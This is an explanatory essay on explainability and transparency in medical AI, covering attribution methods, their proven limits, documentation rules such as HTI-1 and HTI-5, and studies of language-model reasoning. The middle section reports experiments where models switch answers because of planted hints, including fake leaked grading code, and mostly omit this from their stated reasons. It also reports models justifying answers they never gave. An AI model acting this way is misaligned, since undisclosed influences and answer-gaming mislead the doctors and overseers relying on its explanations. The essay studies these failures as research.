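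Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on non-medical data: criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

For a neural network trained on the criminal records, they compared how each pair of methods ranked the seven inputs. Ten of the 15 pairs had negative correlations for multiple defendants, so one method tended to rank highly what the other ranked low. On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in a given top-11 position less than 10% of the time. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

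Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME gives 30 and 40 for Model A while the Shapley values are 25 and 35, and both calculations are correct. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value covers the whole change from the baseline. The disagreement becomes a problem when people treat all these results as "the reasons" and have no principle for choosing between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with machine learning experience. In 86% of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know what to do.

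*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could reduce confusion for users, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the model. If every method in a hospital's software gave 25 and 35 for this patient, the doctor still couldn't tell whether she was using Model A or Model B.

### Proofs of what attributions cannot show

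*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for the baseline. And if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

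Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise or lower the predicted risk. Whatever score the method gives to blood pressure, there is a model with that score in which the risk rises and another with the same score in which it falls. This holds as long as the type of model is flexible enough, and ordinary neural networks are. A test based only on the score therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than random guessing:

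specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 50% for each, already reaches this limit.

The proof works because the score depends partly on what the model does far from the patient. One can keep the model the same near the patient's blood pressure and change it elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. The theorem assumes inputs with many possible values, so Models A and B, which have only yes/no inputs, are a simpler related example rather than an instance of it.

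Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because attributions might work better on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the model responded, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The datasets covered subjects such as wine, credit and chess, so the results could differ for hospital models, though there is no obvious reason to expect that.

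The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where a score shows exactly how a change in the input would change the output. But linear models are also the ones people are most likely to be able to read without an added explanation.

For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one example, a developer wants to detect whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels would move the output by more than 1%. If there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of such cases with no false alarms. The doctor's question about lactate needs only one extra run, which gives 20% for Model A or 35% for Model B.

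*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof was checked in the programming language Lean. In the earlier lactate example, one round of training may produce a model that relies on the arterial measurement, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the venous one. A faithful ranking has to change between the two models, so it isn't stable, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The remaining option is not to rank the two measurements against each other, which leaves the ranking incomplete (in a third sense of the word).

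The imbalance can be large. For models that add up many decision trees in sequence, the paper derives an idealised ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ²) between the scores of two such inputs, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one input would score about five times as high as the other, even though they carry nearly the same information.

A single fixed model can still be explained. But if the hospital retrains its model, the main reason for a patient's risk could switch from arterial to venous lactate with no change in the patient or the risk.

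### Whether imperfect explanations are worth having

Two papers in 2021 argued against relying on these methods in medicine. In one, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam described how explanations can fail in decisions about individual patients. Because no suitable explanation methods existed, they recommended rigorously validating the models instead and cautioned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

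In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) objected that the reasons given in an added explanation aren't necessarily the ones behind the prediction. People who read it may wrongly believe they understand the model, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They also worried that changing a few pixels could produce a very different explanation. In the later mammogram tests, a change in dose had that effect.

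They rejected the argument that explanations make it easier to establish who is responsible for a mistake. An approximation may mislead an investigator about the real cause. Modern systems can also contain several black boxes, so the investigator would have to combine several partial explanations, each with its own errors.

The objections are strongest against LIME formulas and attributions that a doctor sees once, for one patient, and cannot check. They are weaker against counterfactuals, because the 20% in "with normal lactate, the risk would be 20%" is an output of the black box itself. Babic and colleagues recommend a very similar method, in which users change the inputs and see what the model predicts, but they present it as an alternative to explanation.

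Developers can also reasonably reply that an added explanation can reveal faults that testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether online messages were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical case in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome in both the training and the test data. A model could test well despite relying on the ID numbers, but a list of its most important inputs would reveal the fault immediately.

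In cases like these, the explanation doesn't have to be exact. It only has to give developers something to check, which they can do by removing the headers or the ID numbers and seeing whether the predictions change. Babic and colleagues accept this use and agree that many different approximations may help researchers produce hypotheses and improve a system. But developers can't treat an explanation that reveals no such fault as proof that the model has none. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an input can have a score of zero and still affect the prediction.

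Innani and colleagues, writing about pathology in 2026, take a position between the two sides. They think explainability contributes strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high, but they don't think it is always strictly necessary. They also report that a panel of 37 experts convened by ESMO, a European society for cancer specialists, classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based tests, but explainability as only recommended.

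An explainability requirement is hard to justify if any heat map or list of scores would satisfy it. A supplier could meet it with Guided Backpropagation. A more useful rule would require the supplier to state which question its explanation answers and show, by rerunning the model, how often the answer is right. For the patient with a 70% risk, that would reveal the difference between 20% and 35%.

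## Written reasons from language models

LIME and SHAP supply reasons for models that output only a number, but a language model writes its own, in the same fluent sentences as its advice. Given the notes of the 80-year-old who is breathing fast and has high lactate, it might recommend an urgent intensive care review, explain that the two signs together suggest sepsis, and cite a guideline.

A language model is a neural network that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from all the text so far, including the doctor's question and its own earlier output. It generates its reasons the same way it generates its advice, so the doctor can't assume that the reasons describe how the model produced the advice.

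A risk score has a fixed list of inputs, so a hospital knows what the score could have depended on. A language model takes free text, and any phrase in it might affect the advice. Most systems also choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the same answer in 92% of runs on average, and OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, did so in 73%.

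### Reasoning text, later rationales and retrieved sources

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. The model computes its answer from everything it has already written, so the steps can affect the answer. A doctor can check each step, for instance whether high lactate really suggests sepsis in a patient with a failing heart. She can't tell by reading which steps mattered, or whether the model would have given the same answer without them. She also may not see the original text. According to *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a report on experiments at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers show only a summary.

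A doctor can also get the recommendation first and then ask for the reasons. A rationale written afterwards can be just as useful for checking whether the recommendation is medically sound, but it can't have influenced the recommendation. The model may even justify an answer it never gave. In one of the Redwood experiments, researchers wrote an answer into the conversation as if it were the model's own and asked for an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes kept the planted answer, and when it did, its reasoning almost never mentioned that answer as a reason.

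Other systems look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how software cuts the documents into passages, represents each one as a list of numbers, and fetches relevant ones for the model to use. A doctor can open the cited guideline and see whether it supports the advice. A log of the fetched passages also records what the model had available. But the model may have relied on something from its training instead, and answers can still contain false statements or claims that are hard to trace to any passage.

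Researchers call written reasons "faithful" if they match what led to the answer, so faithfulness is fidelity applied to text. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* uses the same word for agreement with source documents, and reports that retrieval raised the mean faithfulness score from 3.7 to 4.5. An answer could agree with a guideline even if the written reasons misdescribe how the model reached it.

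### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is hard to test directly because nobody knows the true reasons to compare with the stated ones. Researchers therefore change the input and watch what happens. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a common version of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
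3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text gives the hint as a reason.

If the answer switches and the text contains only medical reasons, it has left out something that made a difference.

One of the Redwood cases concerns an 87-year-old woman in hospital with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. She refuses insulin, understands that she will die without it, and shows no sign of depression. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to choose the next step. They added a few lines of code, made to look like leaked marking software, that accepted only option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. Much of R1's reasoning supports the patient's right to refuse, and it describes option C, which was to offer insulin but let her decline it, as straightforward. R1 still answered B, which it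 had not chosen without the code.

The researchers asked two other language models whether R1's text disclosed that R1 had relied on the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it did, and Claude 3 Opus judged that it didn't. When there is no agreed right answer, a faithfulness score depends partly on the judge.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three reasoning models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. R1 still failed to describe the cue's influence in about four in ten of the answers it affected.

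Young later tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 general exam questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. R1 scored 74.8% with one method of judging and 94.8% with another, so measurement may explain part of the difference from Chua and Evans.

Young also searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for hint-related keywords. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A hospital system that displays only the final answer could therefore omit text that would have warned the doctor.

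Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints planted in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

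Hint tests may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In Markus and colleagues' terms, a text that omits the hint would be incomplete but might still be sound. In some larger models, a different test classed as faithful up to 72% of the texts that the hint test had classed as unfaithful, for one kind of hint. For another kind, nearly all remained unfaithful. For a doctor, though, leaving out a bad reason can matter as much as making a false statement.

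### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) cites two medical studies from 2025. In one, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models had relied on familiar patterns. The other, MedOmni-45°, tested models with seven kinds of hint, and none did well on both performance and safety.

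Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When they added a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option for 74% to 85% of the questions, and accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still chose the wrong option 80% of the time.

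As Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't surprising that a model trained to follow instructions accepts what a user tells it. But in a hospital, a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could mislead the model in the same way, and a doctor who read only the model's reasons might think she had an independent second opinion.

Afolabi and colleagues also made the models quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They report that blacking out text corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. However, ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that this test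 used only multiple-choice questions, whereas doctors mostly write free text.

Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test, asking each model to list the clinical concepts behind its answer and then removing them from the question one by one. In one question, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. GPT-4o-mini concluded that she had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and that tests would probably show low parathyroid hormone. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the question didn't change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. The researchers therefore counted the heart defect as a cause of the answer and the facial features as reasons the model cited but didn't use. Across six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

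That figure probably understates how many of the reasons were genuine. Several findings can point to the same diagnosis, and a doctor might also keep her diagnosis after losing one of them. The test can also overstate the number, because some of the changes after a removal may be chance. When Bolla and colleagues only reworded the newborn's case, one of three versions produced a different diagnosis. Wrong answers may be less stable than right ones, which could help explain why cited concepts mattered more often for wrong answers (39.8%) than for right ones (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues instead suspect that the models reach many right answers by shortcuts.

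Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered facts instead of removing them. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute illness and chose the same drug. Across 11 models with public weights, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer.

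Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a fault. The reasoning also doesn't have to mention every change, since a different age may make no difference to the treatment. Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence of a problem when they corrupted the reasoning text and accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the answers seldom depended on it. However, all 11 models were small, with at most 14 billion weights.

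Irrelevant details can also sway newer models. In one selected case from *MedQA-MM* (2026), a 52-year-old woman has had a dry cough, weight loss and breathlessness for three months. Adding a single cue about race or ethnicity changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis. A hospital couldn't rely on the model's written reasons to reveal such an effect.

The Redwood experiments covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though both companies have since released newer ones. The questions came from general exams and advanced science. All 30 models sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely disclosed it. Every model disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, which is somewhat reassuring because wrong hints are the harmful ones. For the newest models tested, the researchers had only summaries to judge, so the summarising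 may have caused some of the omissions.

### Whether a checkable argument is enough

A doctor may not need to know how the model arrived at its advice. She can act on a recommendation if the argument for it starts from facts that are true of the patient and good evidence links those facts to the recommendation, just as a mathematician can accept a proof without knowing how its author found it. MYCIN could describe its own computation but couldn't justify its rules. A language model is nearly the opposite, because it can produce a justification for almost anything.

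*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such arguments help. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

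The results only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the steps helped radiologists recognise mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed it about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those given only the diagnosis. Radiologists shown a list of five possible diagnoses did far worse, accepting a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps (80% compared with 75%). The benefit of the steps remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant in the subset of cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format.

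The main objection to calling these arguments explanations is that they cover only what the model has written down. Even if R1 had written an excellent legal case for appointing a guardian, a doctor who checked every sentence would not have discovered the effect of the leaked code. An argument about one patient also gives the doctor little idea of what the model would recommend if the facts were different, as the mountain sickness question shows. Checking an argument takes time and knowledge, and a reader who lacks them may be persuaded by the prose alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident text increases automation bias, but that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

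A language model's written argument for its advice is better called a "justification" than an "explanation". A doctor can reasonably base a decision on a justification if they can check each premise against the patient and a reliable source. But a hospital that wants to know whether a patient's race affects the advice has to change the race in the notes and run the model again.

### Citations and the doctors who read them

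A citation should make an argument easier to check. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for this patient and decision. A working link shows only that the source exists. The article also describes an earlier test, SourceCheckup, in which some answers with valid links contained statements their sources did not support, even when the model had retrieved documents.

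*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026, PLOS Digital Health) examined both the citations and doctors' opinions of the answers. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital submitted 50 real questions about treating their patients. For the first 25, they used GPT-4o, o1 (an early OpenAI reasoning model) and OpenEvidence 2.6 (a medical system), and rated the answers. For the other 25, they rated answers without knowing whether one of these models or a human researcher had written them.

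The models supplied 1,344 citations, of which 78% existed, but the rate varied widely between systems. About 65% of o1's citations were invented, while none of OpenEvidence's were. The human researchers' citations were all real. Of the models' citations that existed, 88% were relevant to the question.

These differences had little effect on the physicians' satisfaction. Their median rating of the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages, and ratings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the citations. In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the overall scores did not differ significantly.

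Ben Shitrit and colleagues conclude that physicians should not be the gatekeepers who validate such answers. This goes a little further than their evidence supports. None of the eight questionnaire items asked about the references, so satisfied doctors may have overlooked invented sources, but the study does not show that they would miss them if asked to check. It also involved only five physicians and did not test whether the advice was medically correct. Several authors work for the study's sponsor, although a blinded researcher who had not collected the data did the analysis. Even so, it makes sense to have software check whether a reference exists before a doctor sees it, which would leave her more time for the harder task of judging whether it is relevant and supports the answer.

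### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can study a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text, instead of relying on what it writes. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models. Afolabi and colleagues, who had access only to inputs and outputs, recommend that future studies examine the internal activity of open medical models.

Evidence from general-purpose models gives reason for caution. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that translate a model's activations into a form people can read. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third breaks them down into labelled features.

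The test was whether a tool helped an AI system predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The AI system read the original conversation and estimated, with or without a tool, whether an edit would make a difference. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

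None of the three tools improved the predictions, for Gemma or for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The tool that writes sentences produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they do detect real information. They may be more useful, for example, for discovering that a medical model represents a patient's race than for showing that race changed a particular recommendation.

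Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models on the results of thousands of edits. The models became much better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. But the researchers point out that anyone with access to a model can make the edit and see what changes. This takes several runs, because a language model's answer may vary by chance.

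## Transparency: what is disclosed about a system

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, such as where a prediction model's training data came from, how well the model did for men and for women, and which faults its supplier knows about. A hospital can learn a great deal from these disclosures without learning why the model gave one patient a 50% risk. Innani and colleagues call a system transparent if its makers have disclosed enough for others to scrutinise, reproduce, monitor and govern it. They would judge transparency by checking the disclosures against a list, such as a regulator's.

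### An open network and a secret formula

Suppose a university publishes a neural network that predicts transfer to intensive care from 31 measurements. Anyone can download the code, the weights and a description of the training patients. Other hospitals can test the network on their own records and find out which groups it works poorly for. But when the network gives a patient a 50% risk, even the people who built it can't say why, although publication makes the question easier to investigate.

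Suppose a company sells the invented three-input formula and keeps it secret. The screen shows the 80-year-old's risk as 50%, and says it would be 18% with normal lactate and 27% with normal breathing. Both statements are true, and a doctor can use them. But the hospital doesn't know whose records the company used, how often the predictions come true, or whether the product has worked anywhere else. It also can't confirm the statements unless the company lets staff enter altered values and compare the results.

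Pierce and colleagues note that providing one of these properties does not necessarily ensure the other. The two can also conflict. A logistic regression with 31 yes/no inputs has 32 unknown numbers: one weight per input and a starting value. A customer who obtained exact risks for 32 well-chosen patients could work out the formula. A company that wants to keep the formula secret therefore has a reason to give vaguer explanations.

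### The European expert group and a rival meaning

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, make transparency a key requirement and treat explainability as one means to it. Amann and colleagues (2022) list other means that the group recognises, including detailed documentation of datasets and algorithms and open communication about a system's capabilities and limits. The group considers explainability useful but not necessary, though developers who leave it out have to make up for it with other kinds of transparency.

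A hospital deciding whether to buy a model may learn more from good documentation than from any number of explained predictions. But a doctor who knows that 14% of a system's alerts prove right knows only how sceptical to be in general, not whether the alert for her patient is right. She also can't learn what drove that patient's score from a document written in advance.

Many computer scientists, including Zachary Lipton, instead call a model "transparent" if a person can read it directly. In that sense, Epic's Deterioration Index was a transparent kind of model even while the company kept its details secret, and the university's published network is opaque. Bakumenko and colleagues mix the two senses, since their "Transparent Design" covers both reasons for individual predictions and documentation of the training data and software versions.

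Pierce and colleagues quote a third usage, in which transparency means procedures that make the inside of a black box interpretable. These procedures are post-hoc explanation methods. Pierce and colleagues also report the objection that relying on them gives the user a second algorithm to understand.

### Semantic transparency and the 44 definitions of kidney injury

Pierce and colleagues argue that semantic transparency, which is clarity about exactly what a system's inputs and outputs stand for, has to come before other kinds of disclosure. Without it, a doctor can't know what action a prediction calls for, and nobody can say precisely how accurate the prediction is, because it isn't clear what would make it true.

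Their main example is acute kidney injury, which can mean anything from a mild decline to complete loss of kidney function. A review they cite found 44 different definitions in prediction models for the condition. Most of the models supposedly used the same definition, from the international guideline body KDIGO, but their developers had interpreted it differently. Most of these interpretations left out urine output, the part of the definition that best predicts how patients will do.

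Developers who do include urine output still have to turn the definition into code. One KDIGO criterion is an output below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour during 12 hours. Pierce and colleagues point out that "patient weight" could be the measured weight, an estimate, or the ideal weight for the patient's age and gender. "During 12 h" could mean less than 0.5 ml per kilogram in each of 12 consecutive hours, or less than 6 ml per kilogram over the whole period.

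Two hypothetical patients each weigh 100 kg and have an ideal weight of 70 kg. Patient A passes 40 ml of urine every hour for 12 hours, a total of 480 ml. Patient B passes 60 ml in one hour and 30 ml in each of the other 11, a total of 390 ml.

| Weight used | Meaning of "during 12 h" | Limit | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| measured | whole period | 600 ml in total | ill | ill |
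| measured | every hour | 50 ml each hour | ill | not ill |
| ideal | whole period | 420 ml in total | not ill | ill |
| ideal | every hour | 35 ml each hour | not ill | not ill |

Each row is a defensible reading of the same sentence, but no two rows give the same results for both patients. The every-hour reading is always stricter, because anyone below the limit in every hour is also below it in total. A hospital that switched to it would record fewer cases of kidney injury even if its patients had not changed.

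A faithful explanation doesn't remove the ambiguity. "Low urine output raised this patient's predicted risk of kidney injury" could be true of a model trained on any of the four versions of the definition. The doctor still wouldn't know which condition the model was predicting, or whether a treatment trial that used another definition applied to her patient. Pierce and colleagues think the variety of definitions is the most likely reason studies of treatments for kidney injury contradict one another.

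They add that if the terms in the training data are unclear, the confusion will be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to resolve later. This is true if developers keep only a column marked "kidney injury: yes/no". If they also keep the hourly urine volumes, the patients' weights and the code that applied the definition, someone else can recompute the labels under another reading of it. The university's open network has an advantage here if its published code includes the labelling step. Users of the secret formula could receive an explanation for every prediction and still not know exactly what is being predicted.

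### A cost score that people read as health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a more harmful confusion. People treated a commercial risk score as a measure of health need, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. US health systems were using the score to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

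Sicker patients generally cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues linked this difference to unequal access to care. Black patients therefore got lower scores than equally ill White patients, even though the model did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

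The model predicted costs fairly well, which was the task its developers had given it. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so testing it against actual spending would not have revealed the problem. A list of the most important inputs might not have helped either, because past diagnoses and past spending also sound like signs of need.

Stating that the score predicted spending would have been more useful. It would have given a hospital a reason to check whether spending was a fair substitute for need, though it wouldn't have shown the racial gap. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score fell by 84%.

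### Reconstructing a prediction months later

Even when a model is well documented, there may be too few records to explain one past prediction. Suppose the 80-year-old collapses at 02:30, and six months later an investigator wants to know what the system predicted at 02:00. The chart shows fast breathing, and a high lactate at 01:45. The investigator enters these into the formula and gets 50%, which is above the ward's alert threshold of 40%, so it looks as though the staff ignored an alert.

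There was no alert. A nurse took the blood at 01:45, but the laboratory didn't report the result until 02:40. At 02:00 the software had no lactate value, treated lactate as normal and calculated 18%. The chart correctly describes the patient at 01:45, but it doesn't show what data the model had at 02:00.

Whatever logs the law requires, an investigator who wants to avoid this mistake needs:

- the inputs as the model received them, with the time each one arrived;
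- a mark for each missing value, and what the software put in its place;
- the version of the model and of the software around it;
- the alert threshold at the time;
- what the screen showed, including any explanation;
- what the clinician did, when, and any reason she gave.

The versions matter because the hospital may have retrained the model since. If the weight on lactate had dropped from 1.5 to 1.0, a patient with all three signs would now get 38%, below the threshold. An investigator who used the new formula to check a real alert from last winter would conclude that the system couldn't have sent it.

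The software around the model can change a prediction too. A normal lactate of 1 mmol/L equals about 9 mg/dL. If the laboratory switches to mg/dL and the software still counts anything above 2 as high, patients with normal lactate will have 1.5 added to their log-odds, even though the model has not changed.

Bakumenko and colleagues advise developers to document versions and data processing, to decide in advance what a system does when data are missing, and to prepare to record inputs, predictions and outcomes. They want these records mainly to monitor accuracy over time. A table of predictions and outcomes is mostly enough for that, but the investigator can't use it to find out why one patient got 18%. She needs the old model itself, in a form that still runs. With it, she can enter the missing lactate, get 50%, and establish that the late result made the difference.

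Pierce and colleagues quote a comparison between black-box algorithms and aspirin, which doctors prescribed before anyone knew quite how it worked. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many of these algorithms change as they receive new information. A model that updates itself every night could have 180 versions in six months. The supplier would have to archive every version, or keep enough of the training data and settings to rebuild any of them. Updating on fixed dates would be much simpler, but the model would adapt more slowly.

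Because of random sampling, a language model's advice can vary from run to run. The hospital therefore has to save the answer the doctor read and everything that went into the model, including the patient's notes, any standing instructions from the hospital and any guideline passages the software fetched. In principle, recording the random numbers used to choose the words would allow an exact rerun. But a hospital that reaches the model over the internet may not have access to those numbers, and the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model before the rerun.

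If an exact rerun is impossible but the same model is still available, an investigator can run it many times. Suppose it recommends an urgent review in 92 of 100 runs with the original notes, and in 30 of 100 when she changes the lactate to a normal value. This is good evidence that lactate affected the advice, although it can't show that the one answer the doctor read would have been different. LIME and SHAP often rely on random samples too, so recalculating the explanation later may give different reasons from those the doctor saw.

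The clinician's response is easy to leave out of the record because it often happens away from the computer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) discusses a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments for payment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These were payment decisions and the reviewers were not necessarily right, but nobody could have noticed the difference if the programme had kept only the final decisions.

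### Model documentation and the US rule on source attributes

Disclosure usually takes the form of a document about the model as a whole. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend two templates, model cards and datasheets, and say that healthcare versions should also specify the intended patients, the care settings and the known limitations. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) developed a label called Model Facts, first for its Sepsis Watch model. DIHI later updated the label to comply with HTI-1, a US rule that made this kind of document compulsory (*‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*).

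The US health department's technology office, ONC (until recently called ASTP), issued the rule. It applied to certified health record software, which supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to the department (HHS, 2023). From January 2025, developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output and the uses outside its scope. Developers had to give users a plain-language description, either on the screen or through a link.

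The attributes described the tool, not its individual predictions, so a developer could supply all 31 without explaining any score. They could still have helped with the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, since a developer who had to describe the output would have had to mention cost. Whether they would have helped with kidney injury depends on how detailed the description was, because "Risk of acute kidney injury (KDIGO)" sounds complete but fits all four rows of the table above.

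The rule covered tools that the record software's developer supplied, but the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* notes that it generally didn't extend to tools from other companies or to those that hospitals built for their own use. Hospitals also had to interpret the information themselves.

In December 2025 the office proposed to remove the requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes all the source attribute requirements, both for predictive tools and for those based on published evidence. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

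ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The evidence for low use seems to have come largely from developers. According to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the cards. Those reports may well be accurate, but developers also bore the cost of the requirement. In December 2024, just before the requirement took effect, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) was still encouraging clinicians to tell their managers and suppliers "show me the source attributes!"

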